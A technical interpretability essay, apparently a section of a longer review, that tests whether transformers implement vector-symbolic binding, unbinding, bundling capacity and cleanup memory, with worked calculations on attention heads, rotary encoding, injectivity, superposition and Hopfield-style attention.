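Most VSAs bind by some form of multiplication, so a learned binding operator should be in one of the places where a transformer multiplies. The table lists the main candidates.

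| Multiplication | What goes in | What comes out | Inverse | Is "binding" the right word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query–key score | Two vectors | One number | None | Wrong; the VSA word is similarity |
| Attention weight times value | A number and a vector | The same vector, rescaled | Trivial | Wrong; this is a weighted bundle |
| Gated MLP | Two vectors computed from the same stream | Their elementwise product | Approximate at best | Loose |
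| Matrix map of an attention head | A fixed matrix and a vector | A new vector | Only on part of the space | Loose |
| Rotary position encoding | A position and a query or key | A rotated query or key | Exact | Exact |

A query–key score is a dot product, so it reduces two vectors to one number. Infinitely many keys give the same score with a given query, so no operation can recover the key from the query and the score. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some heads use these scores to compare binding IDs, which is what a similarity measure does. Multiplying a vector by an attention weight only changes its length and doesn't bind it to another vector, although Dhayalkar calls these weights "soft binding coefficients".

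Gated MLPs are a better candidate. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use them in place of the plain MLP in GPT-2. A gated MLP multiplies the stream vector x by two learned matrices, applies a nonlinear function σ to one of the results, and takes the elementwise product of the two:

output = W₃(σ(W₁x) ∘ W₂x)

Gayler uses the operation in the middle for binding, and he too describes it as a layer of units that multiply their inputs in a single pass. But in his scheme, every vector is its own inverse only because its entries are ±1.

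How well a second multiplication by the gate recovers the other factor depends on the gate's entries. To calculate this, which none of these sources does, let g be the gate and u the other factor, whose entries are independent with mean zero. Multiplying g ∘ u by g gives g² ∘ u, whose cosine with u is the average of g² divided by the square root of the average of g⁴. This is 1 if the entries of g are ±1 and 0.58 if they come from a normal distribution. If σ also sets the negative half of those normal entries to zero, the cosine is 0.41, and dividing by g instead can't recover the entries of u that were multiplied by zero. A later layer would also have to compute g again, since the MLP passes on only its output. W₃ compresses the product from 14,336 entries to 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, so no linear map can recover every possible product. Leonhart's finding that the elementwise product worked badly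 on trained embeddings is another reason for caution.

An MLP could nevertheless turn an added tag into a bound one. Suppose a layer applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the sum of two ±1 vectors a and b. Checking the four possible combinations of entries confirms that

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + a ∘ b)

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. The last term is a true VSA binding of a and b, and it would keep the pairs distinct if a later layer added the vectors up. This too is an inference from the algebra, and it applies to an idealised code. It means that additive tags at one layer don't rule out binding at the next, so an experimenter would have to check each layer.

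### The matrix maps of attention heads

Knittel and colleagues treat multiplication by an attention head's matrices as binding, as in the *New York* example. As their main evidence that this operation has an inverse, they report that MᵀM is nearly diagonal, with few artefacts, for GPT-2's weight matrices. If M were orthogonal, MᵀM would be the identity matrix, and multiplying by Mᵀ would undo multiplication by M.

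A nearly diagonal MᵀM is compatible with a poor inverse, however. Consider a purely random matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, each column of length about 1. The diagonal entries of MᵀM are then about 1 and the others typically about 0.04 in size, so a picture of it would show a clean diagonal. But each row has 767 of those small entries, and together they contribute as much as the diagonal. If one multiplies a vector by M and then by Mᵀ, the result has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the original. An orthogonal matrix would give exactly 1. Measuring this cosine, or the spread of the singular values, would show which case GPT-2 is closer to. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks different directions.)

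The rank of each head is a harder limit. A head in GPT-2 small passes on at most 64 of 768 dimensions, so its map has no inverse on the full space. If the source vector points in a random direction, those 64 dimensions hold on average one twelfth of its squared length, so the best possible reconstruction has a cosine of about 0.29 with the original.

Knittel and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and call each head a "quantized" operation that uses only some of the dimensions. The twelve heads of a layer could together pass on all 768 dimensions only if they all attended to the same token, and then the layer could not gather information from any other token.

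Fixed matrices also run into the problem that defeats additive tags. Suppose a head copies each person's vector to the country that goes with it, using its matrix A. The vector at *France* becomes france + A·alice, and the vector at *Thailand* becomes thailand + A·bob. Each of these is a proper ordered pair in the sense of Wattenberg and Viégas, who write such a pair as Ax + By. Their sum, however, is

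france + thailand + A(alice + bob)

and this is also the sum when Alice lives in Thailand. The derivation is again not from the literature, but it applies to any scheme that gives each kind of item its own fixed matrix and then adds. To keep two pairs apart in one vector, a model would need a different matrix for each pair. Knittel and colleagues describe this arrangement for two people, whose attributes they bundle and then multiply by M₁ and M₂. In a transformer, that would mean separate heads for the first and second person, and further heads for a third.

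In a VSA, the role can be any vector. Schlegel and colleagues, for example, implement matrix binding by shifting the rows and columns of one orthogonal matrix by an amount computed from the role vector, so a new role produces a new matrix. An attention head's matrix, by contrast, is fixed after training and is the same for every prompt. Matrix binding is therefore a fair description of a head that marks information as "from the previous token", but not of a mechanism that pairs arbitrary items from the prompt.

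### Rotary position encoding

In Fourier holographic reduced representations, a type of VSA, each entry of a vector is a complex number of length 1, so its angle specifies it fully. Binding multiplies the entries, which adds their angles, and unbinding subtracts the angles. *A Grid Cell-Inspired Structured Vector Algebra for Cognitive Maps* (2025) extends this scheme and also treats binding as a phase shift. Designers can represent positions with fractional power encoding, which *Real-Valued Hyperdimensional Sequence Representations with Hadamard Product Binding and Shift Equivariance* (2026) describes as repeatedly binding a single base vector with itself to build a family of related position vectors. If θ is one of the base vector's angles, the matching angle for position t is tθ.

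Rotary position encoding does the same to queries and keys. It groups their entries into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by tθ, with a different θ for each pair. Dhayalkar classes this as a kind of permutation. Judging by the formulas, it seems closer to binding the query or key to a position vector made by fractional power encoding, which he does not mention. The inverse is exact, because rotating by −tθ restores the original.

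The attention score makes use of this inverse. If R with a subscript stands for the rotation at that position, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘk)

When attention compares a query with a key, most of the rotation from rotary position embeddings cancels, and what remains depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of names and countries by replacing one rotation with another. A VSA user would call this unbinding a position and binding a new one.

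Rotary encoding, like fractional power encoding, departs from Plate's requirement that a bound vector not resemble its inputs, because a small rotation barely changes a vector. In a common version with 64 angles, spaced in equal ratios from 1 radian down to about 0.0001, a key moved by one position has a cosine of about 0.97 with the original, assuming that its length is spread evenly over the pairs. This is intentional in both schemes, since nearby positions should have similar vectors.

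Transformers with rotary position embeddings contain a binding operation with an exact inverse, but this gives little support to the view that transformers learn one. Engineers specified the rotation before training, and it binds content to a position rather than an attribute to an entity. The model applies it afresh in each layer, and only to queries and keys. Because the values stay unrotated, each head outputs a weighted sum of unrotated vectors, and no rotated vector enters the residual stream. The model also never bundles the keys. GPT-2 uses an older method that adds a position vector to each word vector at the start, which is bundling in VSA terms.

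### Selecting a vector and extracting one from a sum

Unbinding in a VSA starts from a single vector that contains several pairs. Attention starts from a list of vectors and decides how much of each to use. A simple thought experiment, again not from the literature, separates the two. Suppose a model has stored one value vector for *green* and another for *blue*, and a researcher replaces both with their sum s. The attention weights add up to 1, so the head's output is

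α₁s + α₂s = s

whatever the query. The head can no longer return one colour without the other, because it depended on their being stored separately. A VSA could still return *green* from a single stored vector, provided that its designer had bound each colour to a role before adding.

Dhayalkar's "soft unbinding" is therefore a loose term for what softmax attention does across tokens. "Key–value lookup" is more accurate and is close to his own description of attention as content-addressed memory.

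However, a head does extract parts of a sum within a single token. The residual stream at *France* may contain a country, a tag and other information. If the tag and the country lie in different subspaces, the key matrix can pick out the tag and the value matrix can pick out the country. This resembles unbinding a tensor product whose roles are fixed slots, such as "tag" and "content". It is the most defensible use of "unbinding" for a trained attention head, but the role doesn't come from the text, as *square* does in a question about the colour of the square.

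### Three meanings of "invertible"

Claims about whether transformers can be inverted often conflate three properties. The first is that a binding operator has an inverse, a fixed rule that returns the filler when given the bound vector and the role. The second is that a probe can decode part of the input from a hidden state. The third is that the whole map from text to hidden state is injective, meaning that no two texts lead to the same state.

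Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the third property for standard decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models. If the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and trained for any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes below 1, with probability one every prompt up to the maximum length gives a different last-token vector.

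The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights almost surely misses. This one isn't zero everywhere, because for any two prompts one can construct weights that give them different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent can't move the weights into the measure-zero set.

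They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a collision.

This result could hold even if the model had no binding operator. Nikolaou and colleagues note that individual components of a transformer are not injective. Their theorem works because the set of prompts is finite and the vectors are continuous, so even a single real number could take a different value for every prompt. In the example of the coloured shapes, the theorem implies that the two scenes almost surely give different last-token vectors, but not that the difference is large, that it encodes the colours in a regular way, or that the model uses it.

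The recovery algorithm SIPIT inverts hidden states by search, which is very different from unbinding. It starts with the hidden states at all positions in one layer. To find the first token, it runs the model on candidates from the vocabulary until the computed state matches the observed one. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

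The algorithm runs the model forwards on guesses until it finds a match, without ever applying an inverse. One can identify a password from its hash in the same way. The algorithm needs a separate state for every token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work, although that case is closest to the VSA setting, where one vector holds the whole structure. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but that computing it is difficult.

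Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) make the opposite mistake in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*. They propose a VSA that binds by XOR and a shift, which has an exact inverse, and contrast it with learned embeddings. They argue that learned embeddings have no algebraic inverse, so their parts fuse irreversibly and can't be read back. Many trained models may well lack such an inverse, but it doesn't follow that their parts can't be read back. Zhang and McCoy's trained probes, for example, identified the subject of a sentence from a single embedding over 99% of the time. A probe requires only that the part leave a consistent trace, which it does even in a plain sum of word and tag.

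An exact inverse doesn't guarantee successful decoding either. Leonhart bound a trained embedding to a role with a random rotation, and reversing the rotation recovered the embedding to within rounding error (about 10⁻¹⁵). But when Leonhart bundled four pairs at each step and used each recovered vector in the next, accuracy fell from 100% after two steps to chance after eight, because the other items in the bundles added noise.

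### Approximate inverses and a deciding test

Defenders of the VSA reading can reply that this holds transformers to a standard that VSAs don't meet. Plate preferred an approximate inverse for circular convolution. Kleyko and colleagues allow a pseudo-inverse for matrix binding, which can't recover what the matrix discards, and even let the matrix change the number of dimensions. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a low-rank matrix still permits reconstruction of feature vectors whose length it roughly preserves. If the items a model needs to bind lie mostly within a head's 64 dimensions, the other 704 don't matter. An ordering ID that takes up one or two dimensions would fit easily.

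A later layer may not need an inverse. Kleyko and colleagues describe another way to query a matrix-bound vector, which is to multiply a candidate by the same matrix and check whether the result resembles the stored sum. An MLP neuron could do this if its input weights resembled A·new, as in the *New York* example. But each neuron would test for only the items built into its weights, whereas an inverse would return any item.

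The reply shows that low rank doesn't rule out binding. It leaves a narrower hypothesis, that a model binds certain kinds of item in a certain subspace, which researchers would still have to measure. The reply doesn't answer the objection about fixed matrices, because even a perfect inverse of A returns alice + bob when applied to the sum of the two pairs.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest starting by looking for the echoes that a binding matrix would leave among a model's features. A single linear map that matched many features with their echoes would be strong evidence for such an operator.

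The question of an inverse needs a further test, which could combine that idea with the conditions above:

1. Choose one vector that has to hold at least two pairs, such as the vector at the full stop after *The square is green and the circle is blue*, and collect it for many colours and shapes in both pairings.
2. Fix the rule for binding in advance, either from the model's weights or from sentences that leave out some of the colours and shapes. The rule must produce an operator for any shape, so that nobody trains a separate probe for *square*.
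3. Apply the inverse for one shape to sentences with the left-out items, and count how often the nearest colour vector is the right one. Compare the result with that of a random matrix with the same rank and singular values.
4. Subtract the bound pair, add a new one made by the same rule, and check that the model changes its answer about that shape and no other.

Success on left-out items in both pairings would show that the model has a binding operation with a usable inverse, at least in that subspace. If only separately trained probes could find the colours, the pairing could be decoded without such an operation. If the vectors at the separate words distinguished the pairings but the full stop's vector did not, the model would be relying on tags.

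No one seems to have run this test on a language model. McCoy and colleagues came closest by fitting a formula to the hidden states with some pairs withheld, but they did not look for the part of the network that computes it.

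## Whether capacity results for bundled vectors apply to transformers

A VSA designer can calculate in advance how many items a bundle of a given length will hold. Putting the width of a transformer's residual stream into the same formula works for some parts of some models, but applying the formula to a whole transformer usually means confusing two different things that researchers call superposition.

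### Two meanings of superposition

In a VSA, superposition is the sum of several vectors that are all present at the same time. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) review VSAs as a framework for new hardware and call "computing in superposition" the field's distinguishing feature. For example, multiplying a bundle by one vector acts on every item in it at once.

Interpretability researchers mostly take their meaning of "superposition" from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged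 all five as a pentagon. In this sense, superposition is a property of the whole set of directions, so the five features in the pentagon are in superposition even when an input contains only one of them.

Let D be the number of dimensions, K the number of items currently in the sum, and N the number of items that could occur. VSA researchers use "superposition" to mean that K is greater than 1, while interpretability researchers use it to mean that N is greater than D. Three perpendicular vectors added in a space of 1,000 dimensions are in superposition only in the VSA sense.

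*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains why K and N trade off against each other. Four on-or-off neurons have 16 patterns, enough to represent 16 coloured shapes if only one appears at a time, but this leaves no patterns for sets of shapes. If any combination of features may occur, four neurons can represent only four features. Olah calls the free combination of features "composition" and uses "superposition" for representing more features than neurons, so his "composition" is closer to what VSA authors call superposition. A network can have some of both if only a few of its many features are active at once, so a capacity formula needs both K and N.

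### The basic estimate

Suppose a designer adds K random ±1 vectors to make a bundle s, and tests whether a vector x is in it by computing x·s. If x is in the bundle, the result includes x·x, which is D. It also includes the dot products of x with the other K − 1 vectors. Each of these averages zero with a standard deviation of √D, so together they have a standard deviation of about √(KD). If x is not in the bundle, only this noise remains. Hence

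signal / noise ≈ D / √(KD) = √(D/K)

GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so for a bundle of 20 words the ratio is √38.4, or about 6.2. A natural threshold is halfway between the two expected scores, at 384. This is 3.1 standard deviations above the average for a word that is not in the bundle, and about one in a thousand such words scores that high by chance. With 50,000 candidates, the test therefore returns about 50 words that are not in the bundle, along with the 20 that are.

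A different decoder does much better with the same vector. Raising the threshold to about 70% of the expected score for a true member leaves about one error, counting both false positives and misses. If the bundle holds 20 role-filler pairs, a cleanup memory that picks the best match for one role is right about 97% of the time. So even for random vectors, whether a bundle is overfull depends on the decoder as well as on D, K and N.

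To see how the numbers grow, let δ be the acceptable probability of any error. With the halfway threshold, the chance of a wrong result for one candidate is at most e to the power −D/8K, so it is enough to have

D = 8K ln(N/δ)

For a bundle of 20 words from a codebook of 50,000 and a 1% chance of error, this gives about 2,500 dimensions. Doubling the number of words in the bundle roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed, but making the codebook a hundred times larger adds only about 740.

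### What the theorems assume

Clarkson and colleagues prove a result of the same form for bundles whose entries are rounded back to ±1. If the number of dimensions is proportional to K log(N/δ), a dot-product test classifies every symbol in the codebook correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. Bundles of key-value pairs need the same order of dimensions, and a sequence of L sets needs roughly L times as many.

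They also show that the timing of the rounding matters. If a designer rounds after every addition, an entry of the first vector matches the same entry of the result with probability ½ + 1/2ʳ after r vectors. For ten vectors this is 50.1%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If the designer rounds only once, at the end, all ten vectors are equally likely to match the result at a given entry.

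The main result depends on four assumptions. The designer draws each symbol's vector independently at random, and δ is a probability over that draw. Every item enters the bundle with the same weight. The decoder is a fixed dot-product test with a fixed threshold. Whoever runs the test has the full codebook. Clarkson and colleagues leave vectors with semantic content to future work, so the result does not cover trained embeddings.

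Under such assumptions, the dimension D can almost entirely determine capacity. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, found in two experiments that the number of concepts a VSA vector could effectively store depended only on D.

The theorem also shows that a certain width is sufficient, but not that every code needs that much. Identifying 20 words out of 50,000 takes about 251 bits, and 768 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits. A network with a better code than random vectors could in principle store many more words than the VSA estimate.

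### How trained models differ

Trained models break all four assumptions, though this does not always hurt them. Their feature vectors are not drawn independently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews toy models in which the directions depend on which features tend to occur together. Features that rarely occur together can take opposite directions with little harm. Features that often occur together may end up apart, or may point in similar directions and help reconstruct each other.

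A fixed threshold for detecting whether an item is in a bundle can also fail when vectors are similar. Leonhart found that trained embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so suppose that every pair of unrelated items has a cosine of 0.2 and that an item's match with itself counts as 1. In a bundle of 20, an absent item scores about 4.0 and a present one about 4.8. In a bundle of 25, an absent item scores 5.0, so no single threshold works for both bundles. A decoder that first subtracts the shared direction would avoid this problem.

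The weights differ as well. An item with three times the usual weight adds as much noise as nine ordinary items. In the example with 20 words, one such item lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the others from 6.2 to 5.2 and raises its own to about 19. A model can make its most important features easier to recover by giving them larger weights.

Layer normalisation adds another complication because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the next layer receives it, whereas the VSA test uses the plain sum. The length of a bundle of K items grows as √K, so after rescaling, an increase from 20 items to 80 halves each item's score while the noise stays the same. A neuron with a threshold at half the old score would then miss about half the items.

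Researchers don't have the codebook of a trained network, so they don't know N. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes conditions under which the codebook has a definite size, which are that few features are active at once and the matrix of feature vectors is well behaved. Under these conditions, a codebook with one fewer feature would need twice as many active features for some input. Checking these conditions in a real model is hard. Shi and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well on several common evaluations as fully trained ones.

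The decoder makes the largest difference. In an example from the same survey, a network stores two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each is present 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, because it fails only when both are present and cancel. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. But no decoder can distinguish combinations of features that have the same sum. For example, three features at 120° to each other in a plane sum to zero when all three are present, the same as when none are.

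### One set or every set

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read its features. They required one fixed probe per feature to work for every combination of up to K active features out of N. About K² log N dimensions are enough, and they proved that nearly as many are necessary. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could produce the vector needs only about K log(N/K) dimensions.

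This differs from the VSA result, where a dot product and a threshold need only K log N dimensions, because the two results guarantee different things. The VSA formula guarantees only that a randomly drawn codebook will probably work for any one set of items. Garg and colleagues require a single codebook to work for every set, including the hardest ones. If the halfway test in the example had to succeed for every possible set of 20 words, the estimate would rise from about 2,500 dimensions to about 30,000.

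A trained model probably falls between the two cases, so neither formula gives its capacity. It can't draw new vectors for each text, but not every possible combination of features occurs in its inputs, and training can separate features that often occur together.

Garg and colleagues also show that the cosines between feature vectors are the wrong measure of interference. The vectors for *cat* and *happy* can have a small angle between them and still allow perfect recovery, provided that the probe for *cat* is perpendicular to the vector for *happy* and the probe for *happy* is perpendicular to the vector for *cat*. Knittel and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's word embeddings are nearly orthogonal therefore doesn't show how much the words interfere when the model processes them.

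Some evidence suggests that interference limits trained models. The squared cosine of two random directions in D dimensions averages 1/D, and Shi and colleagues describe a toy model whose loss also falls as 1/D as its width D grows. For open-weight language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent, and the result doesn't establish a limit on the number of items in one vector.

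### Storing features and computing with them

A model has to compute its features as well as represent them, and computing them is far more demanding. Researchers often infer that a model could have exponentially many features because a space has room for that many nearly perpendicular directions, but this inference doesn't account for the computation.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The simplest of these tasks is to rearrange N features in any order the weights specify. Each of the N! orders requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log N. A few n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry contain about n² bits, so N can be at most about n²/log n. Adler and Shavit conclude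 that the number of parameters is a better guide to how many features a network computes than the number of directions available. They also constructed networks that come close to the limit.

Their bound applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out any task in the class, and a particular task can need far fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair among N sparse features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons that receive a given pair of features reads out the AND of that pair. When the inputs are already in superposition, about √N neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the permitted error.

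Such factors can be very large. In the version where each input has its own dimension, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log N, but Shi and colleagues calculate that this is about 25 billion for a million features. These results show what is possible in principle for very large networks, but they don't provide an estimate for a model of a given size.

Even if two features can each be decoded, the next layer may not be able to combine them. Hänni and colleagues give an example in which, for each feature, a plane separates the inputs that have it from those that don't, but the margin is so small that no single MLP layer can make the AND of the two features separable. But they also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests that any Boolean circuit can be read linearly, with some error, from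 sparse features in sufficiently random directions. A successful probe for such a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

Training does not necessarily find these constructions. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It looked as though the network was computing in superposition, because it beat one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study traced the advantage to a linear mixture of the features that the set-up had accidentally added to the targets, and the advantage disappeared when the mixture was removed. When other researchers penalised large errors more heavily, training did produce a code in which features shared neurons, with five to seven neurons for each feature.

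The table compares the quantities people may mean by "capacity." It leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

| What has to succeed | Growth |
|---|---|
| Nearly perpendicular directions exist | N grows exponentially with D |
| A dot-product test finds the members of a given random bundle | D ≈ K log N |
| One set of linear probes works for all combinations of K features | D ≈ K² log N |
| A sparse search works for all combinations of K features | D ≈ K log(N/K) |
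| A layer can compute any set of N features from a specified class | N ≤ about D²/log D |

### Linear attention as a memory of fixed size

Capacity arguments apply much more directly to attention without softmax, whose keys and values fit into a single tensor product representation T. The layer updates T at each token:

new T = T + vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ

T stays the same size however long the text is. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) derive from this a limit on how many keys can be used without crosstalk. Retrieval is free of crosstalk only if the keys are all perpendicular to each other, and there can be at most 64 such keys if each has 64 entries.

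Schlag and colleagues tested the limit by training attention layers to store random key-value pairs and return the value for one key. The linear layer with 64-entry keys began to accumulate errors at about 60 pairs. They then expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 entries with a fixed nonlinear function, and in each case errors began as the number of pairs approached the number of entries. Softmax attention did better than all the linear versions, although it was hard to train to full convergence with more than 500 keys.

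These layers thus fail in the same way as a tensor product with too many roles. The formula for random vectors describes them less accurately. If the 64-entry keys had been random, the crosstalk from 60 pairs would have been about as strong as the value itself. But the trained layer had very little error with just under 60 pairs, so it must have learned nearly perpendicular keys.

Plain addition also can't replace an old value. If the text first pairs a key with 3 and later with 7, T contains both. Schlag and colleagues therefore let the layer retrieve the value v̄ that T currently returns for the key, and then write only the difference:

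new T = T + β(v − v̄) ⊗ k

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. In a test with 20 keys, whose values changed during the sequence, this rule worked and plain addition failed, although the number of keys was below the limit.

The new rule also improved language modeling. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, small models with 16-entry keys read 256 words at a time, although at most 16 such keys can be perpendicular to one another. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 38.3 with plain addition and 35.5 with the new rule, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary transformer. When slightly larger models carried T over from one segment of text to the next, perplexity rose above 260 with plain addition but was 29.4 with the new rule. So the practical capacity of such a layer also depends on what it overwrites, which the formulas for bundles don't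 include.

Several recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, use variants of this rule in some layers and ordinary softmax attention in others. Anyone asking about capacity in these models has to specify which layer they mean.

### A cache that grows with the text

In an ordinary attention head with 64-entry keys and values, the key-value cache grows by 128 numbers per token. After 32 tokens it is as large as a 64 × 64 matrix T, and after 10,000 tokens it is more than 300 times as large. Adding a key-value pair doesn't change the vectors already stored, so the √(D/K) of a bundle doesn't describe how many pairs the head can keep.

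The head still has to find the right entry. Suppose that the right key has a score g points higher than each of the other K − 1. For the softmax to put 99% of its weight on that entry, g must be

g = ln(K − 1) + ln 99

The necessary gap is 11.5 for a thousand entries and 18.4 for a million. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, K, whereas linear attention needs keys with as many dimensions as there are pairs to avoid crosstalk entirely. "Capacity" is a misleading word for this limit, which concerns how well the model can distinguish addresses.

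However, the vector at a single token has a fixed size. If a model gathers the contents of a whole sentence in the vector at the full stop, as in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, those contents could interfere as they do in a bundle. Interference could also occur in the blend that an attention head produces when it attends to many tokens at once. The VSA estimate is a reasonable first guess in both cases, but it needs a measured K and a decoder that matches what the next layer does.

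### Interference or faulty addressing

A plain bundle is a sum, so the order in which items are added doesn't affect it. Adding more items should therefore lower accuracy equally for the first, middle and last items. But language models tend to be less accurate on items in the middle of a list, and their wrong answers often come from neighbouring positions. These patterns are evidence that the models don't store all the pairs in a simple bundle, and that the interference Dhayalkar blames for variable confusion isn't the only cause of these errors.

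More elaborate bundles can have uneven errors too. Rounding after every addition makes the oldest items fade, although that would spare only the end of the list. Position codes that change gradually, as in fractional power encoding, would make a query for the tenth item also return some of the ninth and eleventh. The pattern of errors alone doesn't show whether stored items have interfered with each other or the model has attended to the wrong position.

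An experimenter could separate the two by correcting the address and leaving the contents alone. Path patching, which Oh and Demberg use, can identify the attention heads that fetch the answer. For questions the model gets wrong, the experimenter would force those heads to attend to the right item. The experimenter would then run further tests with added pairs and with an address taken from a shorter list.

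| Change | If contents interfere in a shared vector | If the address is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Force the heads to attend to the right item | Answers stay wrong | Answers become right |
| Add pairs to the same stored vector, with attention held fixed | Accuracy falls for every pair in that vector | Little change |
| Supply an address for the same item from a shorter list | Little improvement | Large improvement |

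A fair test needs text with facts that the model has to collect in one vector, such as several attributes of a person that it retrieves from the full stop. A list such as *Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie* is unsuitable because the vector at *pie* nearly always contains *pie*, so forcing attention there would almost guarantee success. The experimenter would first have to check that the answer comes from the collecting vector, because a head that can still attend to the original words would bypass any interference. The linear layers of a hybrid model would make a useful comparison, because there the experimenter could use the stored key itself as the query. This removes any error in the address, so errors that still grew with the number of pairs would have to come from interference in T.

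## Whether transformers have a cleanup memory

A cleanup memory has to replace a noisy vector with one valid item, not a blend of several, from a stored list that exists independently of the input. Several parts of a transformer do some of this. Circuit researchers also use "cleanup" for a process that involves no such list.

| Candidate | Where the list is | What comes out | Is "cleanup" the right word? |
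|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | In the current text | A weighted average, sometimes dominated by one item | Loose |
| MLP layer | In the weights | A weighted sum of many items | Loose |
| Choice of the next token | In the weights | One token | Exact, but only for tokens |
| Erasure of earlier outputs | There is none | The state minus something an earlier layer added | Wrong; "erasure" is clearer |
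| Flat regions around activations | Unknown | A state that small changes barely affect | Unproven |

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states. If it starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, repeated updates can carry it back to the original, as cleanup requires. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version whose update rule has the same form as attention:

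new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The columns of X are the stored vectors, and ξ is the noisy query. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose that the stored vectors a, b and c are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the query is a noisy version of a:

ξ = 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.3c

Its cosine with a is 0.81. The table shows what the rule returns at three values of β.

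| β | Weights on a, b and c after one step | Cosine with a after one step | Cosine with a after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.426, 0.316, 0.258 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.766, 0.171, 0.063 | 0.97 | Over 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.000 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

At β = 20, one step returns the vector *a* almost exactly. At β = 5, one step leaves a noticeable amount of the other two vectors mixed in, which further steps remove. At β = 1, one step returns a mixture that resembles *a* less than the query did, and further steps reduce the resemblance until the state settles at the average of all three vectors.

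Ramsauer and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the separation of a stored vector xᵢ as

Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − (the largest xᵢ·xⱼ for any other stored xⱼ)

When the separation is large and the query is close enough to xᵢ, a single step almost recovers xᵢ, with an error that shrinks exponentially as βΔᵢ grows. When a few stored vectors resemble one another but differ from the rest, the state can settle near the average of that group. If no vector is well separated from the others, the state settles near the average of all the stored vectors.

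In a transformer, the keys are the stored vectors and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, or 0.125 for 64 entries. Training can make the queries and keys larger, which has the same effect as raising β. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens a head in the language model BERT needs to reach 90% of its attention weight. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half the tokens. Most heads in the last layers needed between 1/32 and 1/8, or 16 to 64 tokens in a text of 512. Most heads therefore return averages, though some in the middle layers are much more selective.

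Even a selective head differs from a cleanup memory. It retrieves from vectors that the model has just computed from the text, so retrieving the vector at *green* doesn't correct any errors in it. The head also returns a value rather than the key it matched, so it can't use its output directly as the query for a second step. And because the attention weights always add up to 1, the head has no built-in signal that nothing matched, although it can put its weight on an uninformative token.

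Ramsauer and colleagues also propose a layer whose stored vectors are learned and stay the same for every input. With a high enough β, this layer would fit the definition much better than ordinary attention.

### Attention as sparse distributed memory

Before naming hyperdimensional computing, Kanerva designed sparse distributed memory, which spreads each item across many units. Each unit has a fixed binary address. To store a pattern, the memory adds it to every unit whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most d bits. To answer a query, it averages the contents of all units whose addresses are within d bits of the query, then rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

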